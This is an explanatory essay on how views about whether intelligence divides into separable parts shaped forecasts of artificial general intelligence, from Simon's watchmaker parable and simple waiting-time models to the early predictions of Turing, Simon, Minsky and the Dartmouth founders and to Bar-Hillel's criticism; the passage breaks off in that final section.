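# How beliefs about whether intelligence has separable parts shaped forecasts of artificial general intelligence

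## What are separable parts of intelligence, and why do they matter for a forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work people can do. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AGI, or a milestone close to it, will arrive. Some forecasters name a single year. Others spread probabilities over many years, usually summarized by the median date, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. People have made such forecasts since 1950. Many of their dates depended, openly or tacitly, on a view about whether intelligence has parts that engineers can build, or testers can measure, one at a time.

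Forecasts of AGI are older than the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The term has never had one agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or a similar concept. Some are based on how much valuable work a system can do, others on occupations or on scores in tests of reasoning and memory.

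In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could take over every occupation completely. "Every task" and "every occupation" sound like much the same thing, so the way a question divides human work can evidently move the forecast by decades.

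### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI, gave the classic account of what it takes for a complex system to have parts. A system is decomposable if its behavior is just the sum of what its parts do independently. Simon's example, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), is a rarefied gas, whose molecules exert so little force on one another that a physicist can treat each as if it were alone. As the gas becomes denser, those forces begin to matter, but over some range they remain weak compared with the forces inside each molecule. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within its parts are strong, while those between parts are weak but not negligible.

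His example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In the equations of heat flow, each pair of cubicles has a coefficient for how fast heat passes between them per degree of difference. In a square table of these coefficients, with the cubicles sorted by room, the large ones all fall in blocks along the diagonal. Every coefficient outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number, ε.

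In a system with such a table, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, each part responds to the others only in aggregate. In the building, once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough, and the cubicles don't need their own.

These properties matter for forecasting AGI because, if intelligence is nearly decomposable, one laboratory can work on vision and another on memory for years with little contact, and somebody can later connect the results without understanding either in detail. Each result would be a module, a part of a mind or program that does one job and interacts with the rest through a narrow connection. Psychologists and philosophers use the word in several ways. Samuels's encyclopedia entry *Modularity* (2026) starts from a loose sense, in which a module is any mental component that is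 suitably distinct and specialized. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a stricter sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), it more or less requires that a module cannot consult information stored elsewhere in the mind. Researchers still dispute how far the human mind is modular in any of these senses. Samuels notes that people have drawn on evolution, computational tractability and the flexibility of thought to argue both for and against modularity.

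Simon did not show that minds resemble the building. He argued that nature contains a great many nearly decomposable systems, although very few of all conceivable systems have this property. He also allowed that complex systems without this structure may escape our understanding, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and computing power. If so, the fact that people can easily describe the mind in parts is rather weak evidence that it has them. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes for an MIT course on computer systems, gives the example of the weather, which meteorologists model as a hierarchy of parts only because that makes the model tractable.

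Parts can also overlap. The essay *Complex systems* (2011) objects that labor unions and business lobbies play large roles in politics but are not subsystems of the state, because they are active in other systems too. Language may overlap with other parts of the mind in a similar way, since people use it to reason, remember and deal with each other. A later essay, *Simon on complexity* (2013), judges Simon's picture significantly incomplete as an account of social processes and notes that he still believed it was adequate in 1996.

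### What forecasters have divided

People have used "parts of intelligence" to mean at least four things. One is mechanisms, such as vision or memory, which are parts of a brain or program that do a particular job. A cognitive architecture is a proposal about mechanisms. It is a fixed design for a whole mind that specifies its memories, its processes and how they connect. The best evidence that brains contain some such mechanisms comes from injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how brain damage can take away a person's ability to recognize faces, or to see color, and leave the rest of their thinking normal.

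Bodies of knowledge, such as medicine or the everyday understanding that unsupported objects fall, are a different sort of part. Expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules about one field, are built on this kind of division. According to Samuels, a mechanism processes mental representations, while a body of knowledge is a collection of them, and a mind might have both. A forecaster who thinks of the parts as mechanisms will ask how many inventions are still missing, while one who thinks of them as bodies of knowledge will ask how many facts there are and how fast people can write them down.

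Economists and most surveys divide intelligence by tasks or occupations, such as translating a contract or driving a truck. This is convenient because statistics on work already exist, but these divisions don't necessarily match separate parts of the mind. Samuels points out that he can play chess, balance a checkbook and book a flight online, but no psychologist would say he has a separate mental faculty for each.

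The last kind of part is an ability measured by tests. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take ten cognitive domains from an established theory of human test scores and assess whether an AI system matches a well-educated adult in each. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but their list is different and includes metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They state that the list describes what a system can accomplish and leaves open how the system does it. They also expect the faculties to overlap and build on one another. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

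A forecaster can easily confuse one of these divisions with another without noticing, and the forecast can go wrong as a result. Ten test scores do not imply ten mechanisms, because an ability can be real and measurable without having a part of its own. Descartes, as Samuels mentions, denied that there was a faculty of judgment because he held that judgments come from the will and the intellect acting together. One mechanism could also lie behind several abilities. A forecaster who reads a list of abilities as a list of inventions still to be made is therefore assuming that each ability needs its own mechanism.

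Forecasters also use "decomposition" to mean splitting a question into steps, a separate practice that implies nothing about minds. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes it as breaking a hard problem into more manageable pieces, which the forecaster can estimate and combine. The fullest example for AGI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which estimates the probability that AI will be doing nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. That is a higher bar than AGI as defined here because it includes price and deployment. The paper lists ten things that all have to happen, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

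Two of the ten steps concern what an AI system can do: that someone invents the necessary algorithms (60 percent), and that someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans (40 percent). The others concern running costs, robots, the production of chips and power, regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4 percent, while the product of the first two is 24 percent. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the other eight steps, which someone who thinks intelligence is completely indivisible could also accept.

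Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low answer, but they say that their figures are properly conditional and that they overlooked no parallel routes. Gwern is more suspicious of the whole approach, arguing in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists tend to fix on one scenario and treat every step in it as necessary, when a technology needs only one path to succeed.

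### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for parts is a parable about time, which makes it relevant to forecasting. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start over. Hora builds assemblies of ten parts that hold together once complete, then joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and ten larger assemblies into a watch. Each watch therefore takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and when Hora answers a call he loses only the assembly he is working on.

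Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece, and write q = 0.99 for the chance that he adds it undisturbed. Let S(n) be the average number of placements it takes to get n pieces standing together. To get there he must first have n − 1 pieces in place and then add one more. If the phone rings at that moment he returns to nothing, so on average he goes through the whole sequence 1/q times. Hence

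S(n) = (S(n − 1) + 1) / q, with S(0) = 0,

and the solution is

S(n) = (q^−n − 1) / (1 − q).

For Tempus, n is 1,000, and the formula gives 2,316,257 placements per watch. For Hora, n is 10, which gives about 10.57 placements per assembly and about 1,174 for all 111 assemblies. Hora is faster by a factor of 1,973.

Simon's own figure was 4,000. In his teaching notes, Saltzer credits Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation is wrong and Tom Leighton with the method above. Simon multiplied three ratios, one of which compared the work each man loses per interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora. This counts only five placements for every assembly Hora attempts, but he finishes nine out of ten without a call, and each of those takes the full ten placements. Simon therefore counted only about half of the work Hora does, which roughly doubled Hora's advantage.

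The error doesn't undermine Simon's point, but Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,116, so the advantage shrinks from nearly 2,000-fold to about 1.5-fold. If the phone never rings, Tempus needs 1,000 and Hora 1,110, because Hora has to join his assemblies as well as build them. Building in parts therefore saves time only if unfinished work is at risk of being lost, and otherwise adds a few steps.

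Simon extended the argument from watches to problem solving, where he suggested that a partial result plays the role of a stable assembly if it is recognizably a step toward the goal. He gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one and will need about 500 attempts on average.

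The same reasoning can be applied to AGI forecasts. Research is interrupted when projects lose their funding or reach dead ends. A working vision program survives the end of the project that produced it, while half of an indivisible mind presumably would not. On this view, believing that intelligence has separable parts is a reason to expect AGI sooner. But the argument also requires that researchers can tell whether a part is right before the rest exists. If they could judge a vision system only by plugging it into a complete mind, they would have to get every part right before they could confirm any of them, however many parts intelligence had.

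Simon's thesis was that complex systems that survive evolution tend to be hierarchies. Saltzer cautions that this is different from advising engineers to begin with a hierarchy, and notes that some large systems, including the early World Wide Web, were invented directly, with no hierarchy at all.

### Ten abilities, all of them necessary

A second calculation supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose that AGI requires every one of ten abilities. Suppose also that the median wait for each is 20 years and that the wait follows an exponential distribution, so an ability that has not yet arrived is equally likely to arrive in the coming year however long people have already waited. The chance that a given ability has arrived by year t is then 1 − 2^(−t/20).

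If the ten arrive independently, the chance that all of them are present by year t is that expression raised to the tenth power. Setting it equal to one half gives

t = −20 × log₂(1 − 2^(−1/10)) ≈ 78 years.

In year 20, each ability has an even chance of existing, so if the ten arrive independently, the chance that all of them exist is 1 in 1,024. If a single cause instead delivers all ten together, again with a median wait of 20 years, that chance is 1 in 2. Forecasters asked to date each ability separately would give the same answers in both cases, but the median date for AGI would differ by 58 years.

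| Independent abilities required | Median wait for the last one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years |
| 2 | 35 years |
| 5 | 59 years |
| 10 | 78 years |
| 20 | 98 years |
| 100 | 144 years |
| 1,000 | 210 years |

The number of abilities affects the forecast much less than their independence does. Each doubling of the number adds at most about 20 years, so a forecaster who believes in a thousand parts predicts a date less than three times as far off as one who believes in ten. Nobody knows the number, and the proposals that Samuels describes range from a handful of general systems to "hundreds or thousands" of specialized ones. As for independence, if two discoveries deliver five abilities each, the second row of the table applies, and the median falls from 78 years to 35.

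Early success is also a poor guide to the total wait under these assumptions. With ten independent abilities, the median wait for the first is only two years. An observer who saw one ability arrive after two years and assumed the others would follow at a similar pace would expect all ten in about 20 years. That forecast would be too early by more than half a century.

The model is crude, and its assumptions make the gap wide. Exponential waiting times vary a lot, and the whole delay comes from that variation. If each ability were certain to arrive in exactly 20 years, all of them would arrive in year 20. Complete independence is also unlikely, because progress on every ability draws on the same computers, money and researchers. A realistic forecast lies somewhere between 20 and 78 years, depending on how much the abilities have in common.

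### Which way a belief in parts moves the date

A belief that intelligence has separable parts can therefore shorten a forecast or lengthen it. The watchmakers and the ten abilities give opposite results because they compare parts with different alternatives. Tempus has to finish a watch in one unbroken run, so almost any division into parts would help him. The ten abilities are compared with a single advance that brings everything at once, and any division is slower than that. The number of parts affects how much the forecast changes, but the direction of the change depends mainly on whether each part needs its own discovery and how hard the parts are to join.

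Someone can believe that intelligence has separable parts without believing that each part requires its own discovery. *Atomic Units of X* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should represent knowledge, cites research in which learning systems acquire their own modules and learn which to use for a given input, so engineers don't have to design each one by hand. One training method could then produce many parts. This is roughly what people hope for from scaling, which means improving a learning system by giving it more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A forecaster can therefore expect the finished system to have many modules and still accept the 20-year date.

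Simon's parable favors Hora most by assuming that fitting two finished assemblies together is no harder than adding a single part. If the phone rings as often as Simon supposed, this assumption hardly matters, because each join would have to take nearly 20,000 times as much work as placing a part before Tempus caught up. If interruptions are a tenth as frequent, about six and a half times as much work is enough to cancel Hora's advantage. The effect of joining on the ten abilities is also large. Suppose a single cause produces all ten with a median wait of 20 years, but work on combining them can't start until they exist and has its own median wait of 20 years. The median wait for the whole is then 48 years.

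Joining the parts may take a lot of work. Saltzer warns that the correct division of a system can be very hard to find among thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible, and that a hierarchy may rule out some function the system turns out to need. Engineers who divided a mind in the wrong places would find out only when they tried to put it together.

Economists currently disagree over much the same question, although their dispute concerns economic growth and not the arrival of AGI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can already invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks. In the task-based model of Jones and Tonetti, growth does speed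 up, but remarkably slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their results as output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this assumption about bottlenecks.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor replies that AI will automate the remaining tasks sooner than Jones considers possible. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. The blogger attributes the disagreement to how much each of them expects weak links to hold growth back, and suspects that they differ on this because they have different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be.

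## Why did AI's founders expect human-level machines within a generation?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that computers would be able to pass for people in conversation by about 2000, and he compared two ways to do this. Programmers could write out an adult mind by hand, or write something much simpler and teach it. The founders of AI whose forecasts people still quote mostly wrote their programs by hand and expected success within ten, twenty or thirty years.

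### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing (1950) made his forecast about the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This is a lower standard than AGI, because a program could meet it and still be unable to do most human work.

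He thought the main obstacle was programming, and he estimated the size of the job from the brain. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end, supposed that most of this capacity held visual impressions, and concluded that 10^9 digits should be enough for the game, at least if the machine's human rival was blind. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Hence

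60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

One programmer would need about 2,700 years. The total is right only if all sixty programmers work every day of the year and, as Turing added, nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. It also assumes that they can write a mind in separate portions, because it allows no time for making one person's digits work with another's. Turing did not defend that assumption. He remarked that some faster method seemed desirable.

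Turing's faster method was the child machine. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers could write the mechanism quickly and teaching would fill the pages. This divided the problem into a program and an education, but he warned that the two were closely connected. An experimenter would have to build a machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but he did not estimate how long it would take to find a machine worth teaching. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

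No program met Turing's standard in 2000. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, after instructing it to adopt a persona. Interrogators correctly identified the human only 27 percent of the time, so Turing's forecast was about 25 years early. GPT-4.5 was also much closer to his child machine than to the work of sixty programmers, since training on text produced nearly all of its abilities.

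### Ten men for two months

AI took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". The conjecture leaves open whether anyone can describe the features one at a time, but the organizers more or less assumed so when they divided their agenda into seven topics: programming computers, using language, networks of artificial neurons, measuring the difficulty of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

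The list mixes different kinds of parts. Language is an ability, a network of neurons is a possible mechanism, and the difficulty of calculations is a topic in mathematics. The list has no heading for seeing or moving, although the organizers wanted machines to form abstractions from sensory data.

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but it gave no date for a machine as capable as a person. It predicted only that ten men working for two months would make a significant advance on one or more of the problems it listed. It also said the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, not the capacity of computers. If that was right, a few good ideas could bring rapid progress without better hardware. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, said fifty years after the workshop that it had disappointed him mainly because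 AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought (quoted in Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy, 2016).

### A program that proved theorems

By the summer of the workshop, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a working program, the Logic Theorist, that proved theorems in symbolic logic. A user gave it axioms, some theorems it could treat as already proved, and a new statement to prove. One way to find a proof is to generate every possible proof in turn. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that their best procedure of this sort would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

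The Logic Theorist worked backward from the statement it had to prove. To prove B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B". If it found one, it then had to prove A, which might be easier, and it continued until it reached something already known. Newell and his colleagues called such methods heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. They tested the program on the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of the program's proofs was more elegant than the one in the book.

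The next program was meant to be less specialized. In the summer of 1957, Newell and Simon studied a record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems. Simon (1997) recalls in *Allen Newell* that they found in it a method they named means-ends analysis. The problem solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, remembers an action that usually reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. A traveler in Boston who wants to be in Chicago notices a difference in distance, remembers that airplanes reduce distances, and then has the smaller problem of getting to the airport.

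The General Problem Solver applied one general method to problems in several fields. Someone first had to give it a way of representing the problem, a set of possible actions, and information about which actions reduced which differences between the current state and the goal, although Simon adds that the team found ways for it to learn some of this. The design divides intelligence into a general method and separate bodies of knowledge. On that view, researchers have to solve the hard part, the method, only once, and then only have to describe each new field. Newell, Shaw and Simon expected the mental program people use to solve mathematical problems to resemble the one they use to choose a chess move. They also said their theory left out most questions about the senses and movement.

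### Four predictions for 1967

Simon announced the predictions on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, in a talk that he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The General Problem Solver could have contributed little to them beyond the idea of means-ends analysis, because Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) came more than a year later. In extracts from the talk reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, Simon warned that there were still very few successful programs of this type. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart, one that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music.

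His main claim was that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems. He described three ways in which a problem can be ill-structured: its important variables may be words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy; its goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of an educational system; or nobody may have a practical procedure for solving it. The Logic Theorist had overcome only the third difficulty, because its goal and the rules for reaching it were exact. Its success was therefore weak evidence that computers would go on to overcome the other two.

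Simon expected these four things within ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) gives the full wording and an early assessment of the results.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program solved the Robbins problem, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
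| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Not by 1967, and computer models still coexist with many other kinds of theory |

The two predictions with clear results each took about forty years to come true, four times as long as Simon and Newell allowed. Even these results don't quite match the predictions. Sullivan points out that the 1997 contest was not for an official world title, and that the program proved a statement a person had proposed rather than discovering the theorem. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics, but more than half a century after the deadline. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics count. Simon reported in the talk that a competent judge found the Illinois program's output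 aesthetically interesting, so on a lenient reading the prediction had nearly come true before he made it.

The predictions met opposition at once. *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) summarizes the mathematician Richard Bellman's view that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon never withdrew them. In 1998 he told the computer scientist William Rapaport by email that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

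### Any work a man can do

Simon published his broadest forecast in 1960 and reprinted it in a 1965 book. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". That put the deadline at 1980 or 1985, depending on the edition, and machines still cannot do all such work in 2026.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. That prediction does make Simon's forecast weaker than a forecast of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better than people. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so a manager who types faster than any secretary may still do better to hire one and spend the time managing. In the same way, people could keep their jobs even if machines could do all of them. Simon's prediction about employment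 therefore does not weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, which is at least as strong as a forecast of AGI.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organizers, tied his forecast to the idea that intelligence has parts more openly than anyone. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. As evidence, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he listed compartments that machines had already begun to enter: playing games, learning to play them, solving abstract mathematical problems, and handling expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his deadline was between 1992 and 1997. By the end of that period, computers could play chess at world-champion level, but they could not hold a general conversation.

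In the preface of the same book, *Computation*, Minsky (1967) states that the field's methods were developing "much too rapidly to allow a useful interpretation and interpolation of results", which is a reason to distrust the forecast. He also saw no reason to think machines had any limitations that people lack, but that argument is about what is eventually possible and doesn't imply a date.

A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quotes him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach reports that other researchers thought this optimistic and estimated 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared,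 wrote a long rebuttal, and still called it made up in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser reports that Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, described many of the article's quotations as imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation shouldn't count as a failed forecast by Minsky, and the 15-year estimate also depends on Darrach's reporting.

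Not everyone shared the most optimistic founders' expectations. Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory and a Dartmouth organizer, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

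### A summer for vision

In 1966 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to divide the work of programming a single ability, vision, among summer workers. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) set out the aim of building "a significant part of a visual system". He chose the task partly because it could be "segmented into sub-problems", so people could work independently and still contribute to one large program.

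The program was to take a picture from a camera, divide it into likely objects and background, describe each region, and name the objects by comparing them with a stored vocabulary. In July the group would aim to analyze scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August it would go on to cigarette packs, tools and cups. Papert split the work into ten components and assigned them by name to eleven people. For example, one person would work on finding connected regions with constant surface properties, and three others would work on describing the curves along their edges.

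Papert conceded in the plan itself that the first goal, separating objects from background, was "really inseparable in practice" from the second, describing the regions, because separating objects requires a good deal of information about their shapes and surfaces. In Simon's terms, the interactions between these two parts were about as strong as those inside them, and the boundary was in the wrong place.

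Vision was still on the agenda four years later, when *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) listed a vision project under the heading "Toward Heterarchical Programs". A heterarchical program has no fixed order of control, so the component that identifies objects can make the component that finds edges run again. This design gives up much of the independence between components that had made the 1966 plan attractive. Programs that reliably name everyday objects in ordinary photographs arrived only in the 2010s, and they used neural networks trained from examples rather than a series of hand-written stages.

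### Where the reasoning failed

None of the founders wrote out a complete argument from the parts of intelligence to a date, but their forecasts make sense if they accepted four premises:

1. People can describe each feature of intelligence precisely enough to program it.
2. They can describe each feature separately.
3. The features that they program first are typical of the rest.
4. Joining the finished programs is cheap.

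Anyone who accepts all four can extrapolate from how quickly researchers reproduced the first few features. Simon and Newell said that they based their predictions on existing programs and the speed of research. But the remaining features may take much longer. With ten independent abilities, for example, the first may arrive after two years and the last after 78.

The Dartmouth version of the first premise has survived, because a trained network that recognizes cups is itself an exact description of a way to recognize cups. But the assumption that people could soon write such descriptions themselves was wrong. Muehlhauser quotes Shannon making this point in 1961, six years after Shannon signed the Dartmouth conjecture. Shannon said a computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe in full detail, but nobody could describe the brain that way. He suspected that pattern recognition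 and translation would need a new sort of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described job, and he warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent.

Some features of intelligence turned out to be more separable than others. Chess was almost perfectly separable, which disappointed those who had hoped it would teach them about the rest of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, recall that early researchers believed the essence of great chess playing was also the core of human intellect. Deep Blue won at chess without the rest of that intellect. Language was much less separable. In 1970 Darrach quoted Papert as saying that it took a page of instructions to tell a computer that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

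The third premise, that small problems were a good guide to large ones, did the most damage. Newell and colleagues already had evidence against it in 1958. With all the earlier theorems in its memory, the Logic Theorist proved one theorem in a single step, in about ten seconds. It failed when they removed the earlier theorems. When they restored just one, it succeeded again, but the proof now had three steps and took fifteen minutes. The two additional steps had multiplied the time by 90, or by about 9.5 per step. Two measurements are weak evidence, and the paper suggests only that time increased "perhaps exponentially" with the number of steps. But at that rate a ten-step proof would have taken nearly 200 years, and a computer a thousand times as fast could have managed only about three more steps in the same time.

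Each additional step in a problem multiplies the number of sequences that a program may have to try, which is known as the combinatorial explosion. Heuristics delay the explosion without preventing it. Suppose a program has 30 options at every step and good heuristics reduce them to three. On a ten-step problem, the heuristics cut about 590 trillion sequences to 59,049, and the difficulty seems to be over. But on a 31-step problem, the same heuristics still leave about 620 trillion sequences.

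Intermediate results can avoid the explosion, much as a click from each correctly set dial helps the thief in Simon's example of the faulty safe. In the main test of the Logic Theorist, however, Whitehead and Russell had supplied these intermediate results by arranging their theorems in a helpful order. A program working on a new problem has no such arrangement to follow. A 1982 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser called the resulting mistake the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system was the first step toward a practical, intelligent machine.

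The early successes were also misleading because they came in subjects such as logic and chess, which are hard for people but proved easier to program than recognizing a cup or walking across a stony field. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew attention to this in the 1980s, and researchers now call it Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years and made them largely unconscious, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people can often state the steps they follow. The founders therefore began with the abilities that were easiest to describe and took them as representative of intelligence as a whole. Turing's blind machine and the Logic Theorist, which had no senses, both left out much of what was difficult to program. The paradox applies mainly to hand-written programs, since learning systems now recognize faces and speech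 well.

Simon identified several skills that remained difficult for machines for decades. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes him as writing in 1960 that people kept their greatest advantage over machines in flexible problem solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in using their legs on rough ground. But in the same essay Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, so he evidently thought these skills would be expensive to automate but didn't see them as a reason to expect a later date.

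Correcting the third premise did not guarantee a better forecast. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, matching a baby would mostly require a larger machine, and matching a baby Newton only slightly more. This is roughly the order of difficulty that Moravec later described. Muehlhauser reports that Good guessed the whole sequence would be complete in 1978.

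The fourth premise was hardly tested, because most of the parts were never built. The robot Shakey came closest to testing it. Darrach described Shakey as five systems, for sensation, reason, language, memory and ego, that cooperated harmoniously. But the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that it could barely get along a straight corridor. The trouble could have been bad parts or bad connections between them, and we can't tell which from the robot's performance alone.

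## Did those who thought intelligence indivisible forecast any better?

Several critics rejected the founders' assumption that people could describe intelligence one feature at a time. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that understanding even an ordinary sentence may require anything its reader knows. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, thought that computers would do many separate jobs well but that these abilities would not combine into a general intelligence. Jerry Fodor later held that perception has modules but reasoning does not. All four expected less than the founders did, and they were right up to about 2000, but their arguments fit what happened afterward less well.

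### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) asked how a computer would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. But no dictionary lists the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens, and the neighboring words don't show which kind of pen is meant. A translation machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which Bar-Hillel dismissed as chimerical. What people know is in a sense infinite, since anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

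Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and he recommended machines that worked with a human editor. He attributed his colleagues' greater optimism to a mistake he called the "80 per cent fallacy", a name he borrowed. If each of the twenty words in a Russian sentence has two English renderings on average, the sentence has about 2^20 renderings, or a million. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated 99.99 percent of them and seems nearly finished. But picking one of the remaining 81 takes more than six yes-or-no decisions, compared with twenty for the original million. Almost a third of the work would remain even if every decision were equally hard, and Bar-Hillel thought the last ones were by far the hardest.

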